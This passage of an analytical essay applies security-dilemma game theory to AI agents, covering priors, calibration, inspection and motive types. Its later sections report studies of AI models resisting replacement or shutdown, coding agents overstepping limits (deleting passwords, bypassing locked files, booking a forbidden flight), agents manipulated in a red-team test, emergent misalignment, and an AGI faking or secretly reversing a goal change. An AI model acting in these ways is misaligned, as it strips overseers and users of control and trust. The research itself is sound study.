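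In the worked example, a very accurate test almost eliminates fights between security-seekers. Kydd used a one-shot model to argue similarly in his 2005 book that tragic spirals should be a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that this conclusion can fail when players meet repeatedly and each cares only about the current round. In their model, players misread actions rather than motives. One player makes a peaceful move, the other sees it as hostile and responds in kind in the next round, and the first cannot tell whether the other is greedy or has misread its move. If misreadings are rare enough, a single one in the first round leads to permanent conflict, because a player who sees hostility is then unlikely to attribute it to a misreading.

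When players remember only the last move, the conflict eventually ends, but greater accuracy still reduces hostility less than one would expect, because each of the rarer misreadings causes many more rounds of hostility. After many rounds, the players know that a misreading could have started the conflict long ago, so current hostility is no longer strong evidence of motives, and one of them tries peace again. Suppose 20% of players are greedy, and peace is worth 1, open conflict 0, and a surprise attack 0.5 to the attacker and −1 to the victim. If players misread 10% of peaceful moves, two security-seekers start afresh every 4 rounds, and at least one of them is hostile in 23% of all rounds. If they misread 1%, they start afresh every 30 rounds, and the share of hostile rounds falls to 14%. If they misread 0.1%, they start afresh every 289 rounds, and the share is 13%.

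The result changes if each player can see how the other read its move. A player whose peaceful move was misread then understands why the reply was hostile and keeps trying. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that, under this condition, two security-seekers with full memories eventually reach lasting peace with certainty. AI agents could imitate this by keeping a shared log of how each has interpreted the other's actions, or by telling each other when one has failed a test. But telling a greedy agent which tests it failed also teaches it how to pass the next ones.

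## Whether agents trained differently share a common prior

The less accurate a test is, the more the tester's starting assumptions matter. In the worked example, an alarming message raises an agent's belief that the other is greedy from a prior of 0.2 to 0.37. If the agent's prior were 0.55, the same message would raise it to 0.74. Kydd's model excludes such differences by assuming a common prior, but if developers train their agents on different data, there is no obvious reason the agents would share one.

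### What the common prior does

Players with a common prior can disagree only if their evidence differs, so each can infer what the other has seen from the other's words and actions.

Suppose two agents share a prior of 0.2 that a third agent is greedy, and each tests it with an error rate of 0.3. One gets an alarming result and raises its estimate to 0.37. The other gets a reassuring result and lowers its estimate to 0.10. If they exchange these figures, each can tell which result the other got. The two results cancel out, and both agents return to 0.2.

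Now suppose the second agent's prior is 0.55. A reassuring result lowers its estimate to 0.34, close to the first agent's 0.37 after an alarm, so the two agents seem to agree although their evidence points in opposite directions. If each knows the other's prior, they can still pool their evidence, which cancels out and returns them to their priors of 0.2 and 0.55, further apart than before. If each instead assumes that the other shares its own prior, both misread honest reports. The first agent expects to hear 0.37 or 0.10, so it takes 0.34 as a rough version of 0.37, counts two alarms and raises its estimate to 0.58. The second expects 0.74 or 0.34, so it takes 0.37 as a sign of reassurance and lowers its estimate to 0.18.

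In 1976, the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two agents have the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. He first gave a formal definition of common knowledge, as Bonanno and Nehring (1997) recount in *Agreeing to Disagree*. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The theorem holds however different the agents' evidence is, and even if they do not share it. As long as one agent learns something new from the other's probability, it has a reason to revise its own.

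### The dispute over the assumption

People often disagree openly and trade on their disagreements. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, gives the example of an asset worth either 1 or 2. Its owner thinks the low value is twice as likely as the high one, and so values the asset at 4/3. A buyer thinks the reverse and values it at 5/3. At a price of 3/2, both expect to gain. If they had a common prior, it could not be common knowledge that both expect to gain, because the buyer would infer from the owner's willingness to sell that the owner had bad news.

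The usual defence of the common prior assumption is named after John Harsanyi, who founded the theory of games with private information. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, summarises it as the view that perfectly rational agents with the same information have nothing to disagree about. A more practical defence is that economists could explain any behaviour if they were free to choose people's priors. However, *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* rejects the claim that "anything can happen" once the assumption is relaxed. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept that people have their own utilities but not their own probabilities, when the standard theory of rational choice derives both separately for each person.

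A defender of the common-prior assumption could say that agents trained on different data share a prior but acquired different evidence in training. Aumann defended the assumption in a similar way in 1998, arguing that if players' probabilities differ, one can always imagine an earlier stage at which they agreed. Hédoin considers this defence purely formal, even tautological. It also does little to help Kydd's model, because the step from 0.37 to 0.66 in the worked example requires an agent to know how often a peaceful opponent would arm. If the opponent's training counts as private evidence, the agent needs to know what training its opponents might have had and how each kind would affect them.

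Hédoin also reports an objection by the economist Faruk Gul, who argued that priors mean something only if the players held those beliefs at some earlier time, and are otherwise just a device for describing the players' present beliefs. Trained agents have such a time, between the end of training and the first message. Whether two agents share a prior is therefore a question of fact, and a developer could investigate it by giving both the same description of an unfamiliar opponent.

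A defence by the economist Robin Hanson applies more directly to trained agents. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, considers what a rational agent should think about where its prior came from. Suppose a woman is more optimistic than her sister only because she happened to inherit a gene for optimism. She has no reason to think that her outlook fits the facts better than her sister's. Hanson turns this into a condition on an agent's prior pᵢ:

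q(E | p₁, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E).

Here q is what agent i would believe if it did not yet know which priors it and the others would receive. The condition requires that once the agent learns everyone's priors, it assigns the event E the same probability as its own prior does. So if swapping two agents' priors would not change how likely E is, the two priors must agree about E. An agent can keep an unusual prior only if it believes that the process that produced its prior tracks the truth better than the process that produced the others'.

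Developers know far more about where an agent's prior came from than anyone knows about where a person's came from. If a developer filled the training environment with hostile opponents to make an agent robust, the 0.55 reflects that choice and is weak evidence about the world. An agent that knew this should discount it. An agent trained on records of real encounters would have better grounds for trusting its prior. Disputes over priors could therefore be easier to settle between AI agents than between people, provided developers disclose how they trained the agents. But Hanson's condition describes what a rational agent would believe, and nothing in ordinary training ensures that a network's expectations satisfy it.

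### Two developers with the same goal

A rule for choosing priors would help only if the agents expected each other to follow it. Hédoin argues that among people, the right belief about how others will act depends on what those others believe, so a criterion that only one person uses may mislead that person. He suggests that membership of a community can provide the missing agreement, if everyone knows that everyone belongs to it. Training on much of the same text might do something similar for AI agents.

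If their agents did not already share a common prior, developers would have to coordinate on one deliberately, even if they wanted the same outcome. Suppose two companies agree on what counts as a fair result between their agents, and each trains its agent to pursue it. Their agreement does not settle what probability each agent should assign to a stranger bluffing. Many answers are reasonable, and the agent's belief may be a complicated property of its network that nobody chose. Clifton, in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, calls this the prior selection problem and illustrates it with a one-shot game about a threat.

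In a numerical version of such a game, one agent demands a payment of 30 from another and threatens to do 100 in damage if it refuses. Some agents can bind themselves to carry out such a threat, while others can only bluff. The target should pay if it thinks the threat is more than 30% likely to be binding. Suppose the threatening agent can bind itself, believes that half of all agents can, and assumes that the target believes this too. It expects the target to pay, so it binds itself. But the target thinks that only a fifth of agents can bind themselves, so it expects to lose only 20 by refusing. It refuses, and the threatening agent has to carry out a threat that harms them both.

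If both agents had held a prior of 0.5, the target would have paid. If both had held a prior of 0.2, the threatening agent would have foreseen the refusal and made no threat. The damage happens only because the threatening agent predicts the target's choice from a prior the target does not share.

The developers could prevent this by agreeing in advance how their agents should form beliefs in high-stakes encounters. For example, they could score possible priors by how well each fits the data both agents have seen, and have both agents adopt the best one. Averaging the beliefs the agents report would be simpler, but a target of threats would then understate how credible it finds them in order to discourage them.

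One objection is that developers who can coordinate this closely could build a single agent instead. But agreeing on a rule for emergencies takes much less coordination than agreeing on everything an agent does, and developers may want several agents for other reasons, such as avoiding a single point of failure. Another objection is that the agents simply don't know enough about each other, and that talking about priors adds nothing. This objection does suggest a less demanding remedy, because it may be enough for one agent to know the other's prior. For example, an agent would not make a threat if it knew the target would refuse.

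A third difficulty is that an agent's beliefs about another include what the other believes about it, and so on indefinitely. This regress is manageable if both agents consider the same possibilities, even if they assign them different probabilities. But the agents may consider different possibilities. For example, one may think it is running a routine check while the other thinks an attack has begun. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (2025) presents logic programs for reasoning about situations like this, in which players perceive different games.

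### When behaviour cannot reveal the motive

Evidence often brings agents with different priors closer to agreement. In the worked example, two reassuring messages with unrelated errors would lower an agent's probability from 0.55 to 0.18. Accurate tests that are easy to run would therefore make the choice of prior much less important. But evidence has this effect only if it is more likely under one motive than under the other, and Clifton shows that behaviour may not provide such evidence, however much of it an agent observes.

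His example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject offers they consider unfair, even though they would get more money by accepting. They might dislike unfair treatment, or they might want a reputation for refusing it.

In Clifton's model, the sum is 1 and the responder regards any offer below 0.4 as unfair. Accepting an unfair offer reduces the responder's utility by F because of resentment, and rejecting it brings an expected future benefit of I. The responder therefore accepts an unfair offer only if it exceeds F + I. Suppose F is 0.15 and I is 0.05 in one theory, and the values are swapped in another. In both theories the responder rejects any offer below 0.2 and accepts any offer above it, so observing any number of these games would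 not show which theory is true.

The difference matters when a proposer meets the responder in a game that both know will not be repeated. The future benefit then disappears, and the responder accepts anything above F. The offer has to exceed 0.15 if resentment is the main motive, but only 0.05 if reputation is. A proposer who thinks the two motives are equally likely to be the main one does best to offer slightly more than 0.15 and keep almost 0.85. If it is 90% sure that reputation is the main motive, offering slightly more than 0.05 gives it about 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 on average, which is slightly more than 0.85. But if resentment is the main motive, the responder rejects this lower offer and both get nothing.

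Clifton acknowledges choosing a prior that favours the wrong theory, and the proposer makes this mistake only if it is more than about 89% sure of that theory. But more data of the same kind would never correct the mistake. Clifton suggests giving agents sensible priors from the start and making sure they can reason about many models that fit the data equally well. He also thinks the problem is worse among strategic agents than in ordinary studies of human preferences, because each agent has to model the others' models of it, which leaves more models to choose between, and because some agents deliberately hide their motives.

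The security dilemma has the same problem. A greedy agent deterred by strong opponents behaves just like a security-seeker, so a thousand peaceful dealings with strong opponents would leave one observer at 0.2 and another at 0.55. But Clifton's argument is about data from a single environment, and a different environment may distinguish the motives. In the ultimatum game, an observer could watch the responder in games known to be one-shot. For an agent that might be greedy, the equivalent is the kind of trial described earlier, in which the agent is safe and has something to gain.

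### Different priors in the worked example

Suppose 20% of agents are greedy. One security-seeking agent has the correct prior, 0.2, but another has a prior of 0.55, and each assumes that the other shares its prior. All other numbers are the same as in the worked example, including the thresholds for arming (0.3) and striking (0.5).

The pessimistic agent always arms, because it thinks the other is greedy with probability 0.74 after an alarming message and 0.34 even after a reassuring one. The accurate agent does not know that the pessimist always arms. If it has had a false alarm and then sees the other arm, its belief that the other is greedy rises to 0.66, as before, and it strikes. So the two fight whenever the accurate agent has a false alarm, which happens in 30% of meetings. Both agents strike in 9% of meetings, and only the accurate one strikes in 21%. If the accurate agent gets a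 reassuring message, it stays unarmed, and the pessimist becomes less suspicious and does not strike.

Too much trust can be just as dangerous. An agent whose prior is 0.05 never arms, even after an alarm. If it assumes that other security-seekers share its prior, it expects them never to arm either, so it is certain that any armed opponent is greedy. The table shows how often two security-seekers fight, assuming that an unarmed agent can still strike.

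| Priors of the two security-seekers | Meetings that end in a fight |
|---|---|
| Both 0.05 | 0% |
| 0.05 and 0.2 | 30% |
| Both 0.2 | 9% |
| 0.2 and 0.55 | 30% |
| Both 0.55 | 51% |
| 0.05 and 0.55 | 100% |

When an agent with a prior of 0.05 meets one with a prior of 0.2, they fight more often than two agents who share either prior. In the last row, two peaceful agents fight every time they meet, because one always arms and the other regards arming as proof of greed. Pessimism is therefore only part of the problem. Both agents apply Bayes' rule correctly but start from a false assumption about what the other believes.

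The accurate agent may have passed every calibration test before such a meeting. Suppose it learned to judge others in a population where all agents had a prior of 0.2. There, it correctly put the probability of greed at 0.66 for an opponent that armed after an alarm. It then meets 1,000 agents from another developer. Again, 200 are greedy, but the 800 security-seekers all have a prior of 0.55. The agent receives 380 alarming messages, and all 380 opponents arm. It still puts the probability of greed at 0.66 for each, but only 140 of them, or 37%, are greedy. Although it is still right about the overall share of greedy agents, it attacks 240 security-seekers, compared with the 72 it would have attacked if their prior had been 0.2.

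The pessimist could also have been well-calibrated in training. If 55% of the agents it met there were greedy, 74% of its alarms were about greedy agents, as it believed. A developer's report that an agent is well-calibrated is therefore weak evidence that it will be well-calibrated about agents that differ from those in the test. Experiments have to measure how well language models are calibrated about one another.

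The two agents can avoid the extra fights without sharing a prior. If the accurate agent knew that its opponent always arms, it would learn nothing from seeing the opponent arm. Its belief would stay at 0.37, and it would hold back. The agents would then fight only if both had false alarms, which brings the figure back to 9%. But this fails if the accurate agent also considers that a frightened opponent may strike first. As in the earlier case in which everybody arms, it then puts the chance of an attack at 0.56 and strikes. Disclosing priors would prevent fights more reliably if being caught unprepared did less harm.

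### When both sides know the facts but still do not cooperate

Giving all agents the same prior would not be enough if they were still unsure about each other's beliefs. Lipman proves that this uncertainty is closely related to having different priors. If two agents in a finite model have different priors but agree about what is possible, one can construct another model in which they share a prior and each holds the same beliefs as in the original about the facts, about the other's beliefs, and so on to any chosen depth. The models differ only at greater depths, where some things are no longer common knowledge in the new model.

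Lipman's construction for the asset example replaces each value with several equally likely copies. The owner cannot distinguish two copies of the low value from one copy of the high value, and so thinks the low value is twice as likely. The reverse is true for the buyer, who thinks the high value is twice as likely. Their disagreement comes from their information alone. The copies eventually run out and the pattern breaks, but the players would notice only after a long chain of reasoning about what each thinks the other thinks. Lipman concludes that dropping the common prior is almost the same as dropping common knowledge.

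Acharya and Ramsay show that a lack of common knowledge can do a lot of damage. In their model, two countries are unsure whether military technology favours attack, which would put them in a Prisoner's Dilemma, or defence, which would put them in a Stag Hunt. Each country privately measures the balance between attack and defence, possibly with a tiny error.

Suppose that in the Stag Hunt, each country gets 12 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. A country then wants to cooperate only if it is more than 60% sure that the other will. Suppose also that there is some lowest reading of how strongly conditions favour defence at which any country would cooperate. A country with that reading thinks the other's reading is as likely to be lower as higher, and if it is lower, the other defects. The chance that the other cooperates is therefore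 at most 50%, below the 60% needed, so this country defects too. The same argument rules out any other candidate for the lowest reading, so neither country ever cooperates, however strongly the readings favour defence.

If the error is at most 1 unit, a country with a reading of 10 is certain that defence has the advantage, certain that the other country is certain of this, and so on for nine levels. It still defects, because to cooperate it must be at least 60% sure that the other's reading is high enough, at least 60% sure that the other is at least 60% sure of the same about the first country's reading, and so on without end. Each step raises the reading it needs by 0.2, so a reading of 10 falls short after about 55 steps.

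The result depends on two conditions.

- Some readings are so bad that a country is certain it is in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Fear then has somewhere to start.
- At every better reading, a country thinks it sufficiently likely that the other's reading is lower than its own. With symmetric errors, this means that a country needs to be more than 50% sure of the other's cooperation before it will cooperate.

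If the second condition fails, cooperation can return. In one of Acharya and Ramsay's examples, a country needs to be only one-third sure that the other will cooperate in order to cooperate itself. This allows an equilibrium in which it cooperates whenever its reading exceeds about 2.15 times the maximum error. The worked example falls on the boundary, because a security-seeker there holds back if it is at least 50% sure that the other will hold back. Any increase in the loss from being caught unprepared would satisfy the second condition.

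Acharya and Ramsay also prove that letting one country send the other any of a finite set of messages does not help. If both can speak but each has only two possible messages, talk still fails as long as a country loses little by defecting against a cooperator compared with what it gains by defecting against a defector. They suspect that costly signals would often work better. The countries in their model are uncertain about technology rather than motives, so the closest equivalent among AI agents is uncertainty about whether a hidden software flaw gives the first attacker an advantage.

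Real agents may not follow 55 steps of reasoning about another's beliefs, and an agent that stopped after ten would cooperate in the example. *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) tests much shallower reasoning in simulations of two civilisations in space. The Hobbesian trap is attacking out of fear that the other side will attack. A civilisation can destroy a weaker one within its reach, and the simulations examine what a strong civilisation does when a weaker one may overtake it. Being destroyed lowers a civilisation's payoff by 1, and attacking lowers it by 0.1 if the civilisation has moral scruples.

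A strong civilisation that reasons at the lowest level assumes that the other acts at random. Even if it has scruples, it attacks more often the more certain it is that the other will overtake it. A strong civilisation at the next level assumes that the other reasons at the lowest level. If it has scruples and knows that the other does too, it never attacks, because it sees that the other would gain nothing by attacking later. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the other has no scruples, it attacks in up to 23% of runs, mostly when it thinks the other is likely to overtake it.

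The margins of error on these figures are almost 25 percentage points, so the results are weak evidence for any particular rate of attack. The title also overstates what the experiment shows. Deeper reasoning prevented attacks when motives were known, but Kuusela and Roy did not compare levels of reasoning when motives were uncertain. Their results suggest that uncertainty about motives can cause attacks even between agents that look only two steps ahead. The weaker civilisation also hid its strength in 31% to 50% of runs when motives were uncertain, compared with at most 8% when they were known. If AI agents reacted the same way, weaker agents would make inspection harder even though they have the most to gain from it.

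Acharya and Ramsay's result holds however small the error is, so near-perfect inspection does not solve the problem they describe. Two AI agents could inspect each other with tiny errors and each become certain that neither has a reason to attack. But each would know only its own reading and would have to guess what the other had seen. Confirming the results by message may not be enough either. If messages sometimes get lost, the sender of the last confirmation cannot be sure that it arrived, and sending another would leave the same doubt.

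Inspection creates common knowledge only if it is a public event, one that cannot happen without everyone knowing it has. For example, an inspector could read a single report aloud to both agents while they are together. They would then have the same reading, and each would know that the other had it, so cooperation could be an equilibrium even if the report were less accurate than their private tests. Both could still defect out of mutual distrust, as players in any Stag Hunt can, but doubts about what the other had seen would no longer force them to.

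## Whether AI agents are either greedy or security-seeking

An inspector can report an agent's motive to both sides only if the agent has a lasting motive. In Kydd's model, a player's motive is fixed once the game begins, so its conduct in round one helps its opponent predict round two. A government's aims usually take years to change, but a software agent can receive new instructions between one message and the next.

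### Where an agent's motive lies

The motive that matters to an opponent could lie in the trained model, in the agent's instructions, or in the person or firm the agent serves. The opponent has to find out something different in each case.

| Where the motive lies | What an opponent must learn | When the finding goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | How the model behaves across many situations | When the developer retrains the model |
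| The instructions | The text that is steering the agent now | When anyone edits that text |
| The person or firm | What that party wants, and what it would order next | When that party's interests change |

If an agent's motive lies in its model, an opponent can test a copy of the model before the two agents meet, and the result applies to every agent that runs on that model. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) provides some evidence that the motive does lie in the model. It reports that models' misconduct when their survival is at stake correlates with a self-preservation trait of the model, and that researchers can influence the misconduct by adjusting that trait inside the network.

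If the motive lies in the instructions, an opponent may learn little about the agent by testing the bare model. The opponent would need to see the actual instructions, which operators often keep private, and know that nobody will rewrite them before the next round. If the motive lies in the person or firm using the agent, examining the software barely helps. A scrupulous agent may be negotiating for a firm that will replace it with a ruthless agent as soon as the talks fail. The opponent then has to guess at the aims of other people, as Kydd's governments do.

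A real agent's motives can come from several of these sources at once. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) reports a test in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that had their own machines and email accounts. The company that trained the model and the person who set up the agent both shaped its conduct, and the agents could edit their own instruction files. The agents also did most of what strangers asked. One researcher with no authority over an agent got it to hand over a list of 124 emails by inventing an urgent deadline. An opponent of such an agent would also have to worry about the motives of whoever wrote to it last. Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures rather than estimating how common they are, and they had ignored the software's advice against letting untrusted people message the agents.

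### The case for two types

The definitions support dividing agents into two types, because at a given moment and in a given situation, an agent either would attack for gain if it were safe or would not.

Another argument is that very different agents will have similar motives. An agent that translates documents and one that trades shares can both do more of their work if they stay in operation and control more computing power. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes this idea, known as instrumental convergence: an agent that pursues goals strongly enough will tend to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both are useful for almost any objective. An opponent would then not need to know an agent's final goals, only whether anything in them stops the agent from taking what belongs to others.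 Since the answer is either yes or no, agents would fall into two types.

But the argument gives every agent both a defensive and an acquisitive motive. Taken alone, it predicts agents that are both greedy and insecure, the kind of adversary that Glaser says the standard advice overlooks. Any division into greedy and security-seeking agents would have to come from the rest of their goals. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) makes the related objection that the usefulness of self-preservation for many goals does not show that agents are likely to seek it, because it may help an agent with one goal and conflict with another, such as respect for what people want. Theory therefore leaves open how many agents belong to each type and whether an agent stays the same type.

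### Models that resist replacement

Researchers have tested most directly for self-preservation, the motive that would make an agent security-seeking. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios in which a new AI system scored slightly better on average than the one in use. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the current system and once as its proposed successor. A model that weighed only the scores would give the same advice both times. The researchers counted a case as self-preservation if the model advised against the switch as the current system but recommended it as the successor.

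Thirteen of the 23 models favoured themselves in more than 40% of scenarios. The lowest rate was 3.5%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the highest was 77.7%, for a version of Grok 4 that answers without reasoning first. The rate also changed with settings that have no obvious connection to a model's goals. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b favoured itself in 69.8% of scenarios at low reasoning effort and in 37.9% at high effort. Describing the successor as a continuation of the model weakened the bias, and describing it as a competitor strengthened it.

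The same trained network answers in both roles, so it favours whichever system the prompt calls its own. This looks more like an advocate siding with a client than an agent guarding its existence. An opponent therefore faces an agent whose choice of what to defend can depend on a sentence in its instructions.

Thorstad examines another test, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided the shutdown and kept solving problems in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing the models to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the researchers added that this instruction took priority over all others.

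A team at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting if the strengthened instruction also explained how to comply. They also stopped if it gave a reason, which was that the model would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. An agent that wanted to survive should resist most when told this, so it seems more likely that the models had been trying to finish the maths problems. The blackmail by Claude Opus 4 described earlier is harder to explain this way, because the model went well beyond any task to prevent its replacement.

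Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible". The label refers to the quality of the evidence, not to a probability. The studies were few and mostly artificial, and none gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. Newer models may show more or less self-preservation.

### Agents that overstep without greed or fear

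According to published reports, coding agents have destroyed companies' live data during routine jobs, with no sign that they had any goal beyond finishing. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such behaviour in *Overeager Coding Agents*, using 500 harmless tasks and about 7,500 runs. In one task, a user asks an agent to tidy a messy folder containing rubbish, project files and the only copy of some passwords. Several agents deleted the passwords along with the rubbish.

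When the researchers specified in the request what the coding tool Claude Code was allowed to touch, it never overstepped. When they removed that statement and changed nothing else, it overstepped in 17.1% of runs. The rate also depended on the software around the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs inside a tool that asks before continuing, and in up to 27.7% inside tools that don't.

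In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) looked for differences between models. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each partway through, and had another model continue it towards a situation where an agent might overstep. In one situation, the agent's login fails and a colleague's valid login is in a nearby file. In another, the agent needs to edit a locked file. In a third, the user asks questions but never requests a change.

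Across 900 such audits of three models, a different model overstepped most often in each situation, so the models cannot be ranked on a single scale from restrained to aggressive. Each model's average score on a ten-point scale of overstepping varied by 0.47 to 0.67 points across situations, while the models differed by at most 0.43 points within any one situation. The model still mattered. When the project's written rules forbade bypassing locked files, two models stopped entirely, but Kimi K3 continued. Only five of the 900 transcripts contained any hint that the model suspected a test.

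*The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates three possible causes of loss of control in a test of five models. Weakening an agent's constraints raised its rate of losing control by 22.8 percentage points on average, giving it an opening for an unsafe act raised the rate by 32.2 points, and pressure to reach the goal raised it by only 3.2 points. The first two causes had most of their effect in combination. The reported figures imply a rate of about 55% when both were present, about 9% with an opening alone, and almost zero with weakened constraints alone. If greed were the cause, one would expect more agents to take an opening even when their constraints had not been weakened.

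*Agentic Pressure* (2026) gives an example of how an agent can justify breaking a rule. The user needs to be in Tokyo by 9 a.m., and a hard rule forbids flying. The agent finds that the fastest train arrives five hours late and tries several alternatives. It then reasons that the strict policy leads to failure and books a flight "as an exception".

This kind of overstepping can look like an attack to an opponent. One agent in the study by Shapira and colleagues destroyed its own email set-up while trying to protect a secret that a stranger had told it. An agent outside the laboratory later put it on an "arrests" list for stealing credentials. The usual response to a greedy opponent is to threaten it, and the usual response to a frightened one is to reassure it. Neither would have helped here, because the agent did not recognise that it was overstepping and was not afraid. Clearer limits help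 more, but usually only the agent's owner can set them.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 17% of the calm security-seekers in the worked example arm because they overstep their task. A peaceful opponent is then armed with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.17 = 0.42 instead of 0.3. An alarmed agent that sees the other arm now gives a probability of

0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24 × 0.42) = 0.58

to greed, instead of 0.66. That is still above 0.5, so it strikes. Fights between security-seekers rise from 9% of their meetings to 16%. If more than about 40% of calm agents overstepped and everyone knew it, arming would be such weak evidence of greed that the alarmed agent would hold back. Occasional overstepping is therefore more dangerous in this model than very frequent overstepping.

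### When training changes the motive

Even a motive that lies in the trained model can change, because developers keep training their models. In one such change, called emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that further training on risky financial data raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

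A company that retrained its agent to take bolder financial positions might change something else about the agent without knowing it. If a rival had tested the agent a month earlier, its results would be accurate for the old model but might not apply to the retrained one.

The retrained Llama does not fit the greedy type neatly either, since most of its answers were still acceptable. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions. It also reports that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could partly predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. A rival with access to a model's workings might therefore learn something about how such training would change the model, as well as how it behaves now.

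### A third type

Conduct that depends on instructions matters most when the instructions could change after an opponent has decided to trust the agent. Suppose in the worked example that, whatever their instructions, 20% of agents are greedy and 60% are security-seeking. The other 20% are switchable, meaning they restrain themselves now but would exploit others under different instructions.

Greedy agents always arm, so an unarmed agent is not greedy. That justified complete trust when there were only two types, but now the agent could also be switchable. The probability of this is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 25%, because switchable agents act exactly like security-seekers until their instructions change. The table shows the effect of further evidence. Each test in the last two rows runs the agent under the other instructions and has an error rate of 0.3, with errors independent between tests.

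| Evidence so far | Greedy | Switchable | Reliably security-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Stayed unarmed once | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Stayed unarmed ten times | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Stayed unarmed and passed one test | 0% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Stayed unarmed and passed two tests | 0% | 6% | 94% |

Restraint can make others at most 75% confident that an agent is safe. A longer record of restraint raises that limit only if the dangerous instructions could have arrived during that time. If a switchable agent had a 5% chance of receiving them at each meeting, ten peaceful meetings would lower the probability that the agent is switchable from 25% to 17%. But if the agent's owner is saving the instructions until they are useful, the record won't reveal them.

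The ceiling does not by itself cause a fight, because a suspicion of 25% is below the 30% at which agents in the example arm and the 50% at which they strike. But the margin for arming is small, and if switchable agents made up more than 24% of the population, with correspondingly fewer reliable ones, a security-seeker that expected their instructions to change would arm even against an agent that had never armed.

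A larger first-strike advantage makes the difference much greater. If the loss from being caught unprepared were 50 instead of 20, striking would be worthwhile once an agent's suspicion of its opponent exceeded 20%. With two types, security-seekers would fight whenever at least one had a false alarm, which would happen in 51% of their meetings. With three types, they would fight every time, as long as each expected a switchable opponent to turn before round two, because each would still have a 25% suspicion of the other even after mutual restraint.

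Asking an agent whether it is greedy or security-seeking is unlikely to settle the question. Kydd assumes that every player knows its own motive, but an agent whose motive depends on its instructions may not know what it would do under different ones, so it could sincerely deny that it would ever attack and be wrong. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave models tasks with performance targets. Some versions ordered the agent to reach the outcome, while others only gave it an incentive. In many cases, models that broke ethical, legal or safety rules under this pressure later judged their own conduct unethical.

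The owner is better placed to help. It could publish the agent's instructions and use attestation to prove that the agent is running on them and that nobody can change them for a fixed period. Opponents would then only need to know how the agent behaves under those instructions.

### Goals that an agent chooses for itself

An agent's type, greedy or security-seeking, would no longer be private information of the usual kind if the agent could choose it. We would normally expect a rational agent to protect its goals. For example, an agent that wants only to make paperclips will judge any new goal by how many paperclips would result, so it will usually prefer to keep the old one. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue for an exception when other agents can see what an agent wants and treat it accordingly.

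In their opening story, programmers consider switching off a paperclip-making AGI because they fear it. It could promise to respect their interests, but the programmers know it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. It therefore rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, because it expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off. Such a change makes sense only if the agent expects it to serve its old goals better. This usually requires the agent to care how others treat it and others to be able to observe its goals at least partly.

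The greedy agent described earlier, which gains 5 from a surprise attack and loses 10 in open war, would do better as a security-seeker if it could prove the change. In the worked example, 80% of its opponents are security-seekers, and they identify it and strike 70% of the time. Against them it expects 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 5 = −5.5. Against other greedy agents it loses 10, so its average is −6.4. As a proven security-seeker, it would have peace with all the other security-seekers. Greedy agents would still attack it, and it would lose 13 on average against them because they would sometimes catch it unprepared. Its overall average would rise to −2.6, an improvement even by its old, greedy standard.

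Pretending to change would give the agent an even higher average payoff than really changing. If everyone wrongly trusted it, it could surprise every security-seeker it met and would average 2. If others caught and struck a share d of such fakes, the average would be 2 − 12d, and a real change would be the better choice when d exceeded about 38%. Verification that is far from perfect could therefore be enough to turn this greedy agent into a security-seeker, but not a greedy agent that profits from open war.

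Miller and colleagues expect other agents to look for evidence that is hard to fake. They add that once others know an agent could visibly change its goals, it will look dishonest if it doesn't. An agent that can change its goals may also be able to change them back. It could hide a program that later restores the old goals, and its new self would have to use resources to search for that program. Fear of such a reversal makes others trust a change less. It also brings back the ceiling in the three-type example, since a converted agent that might revert is a switchable one.

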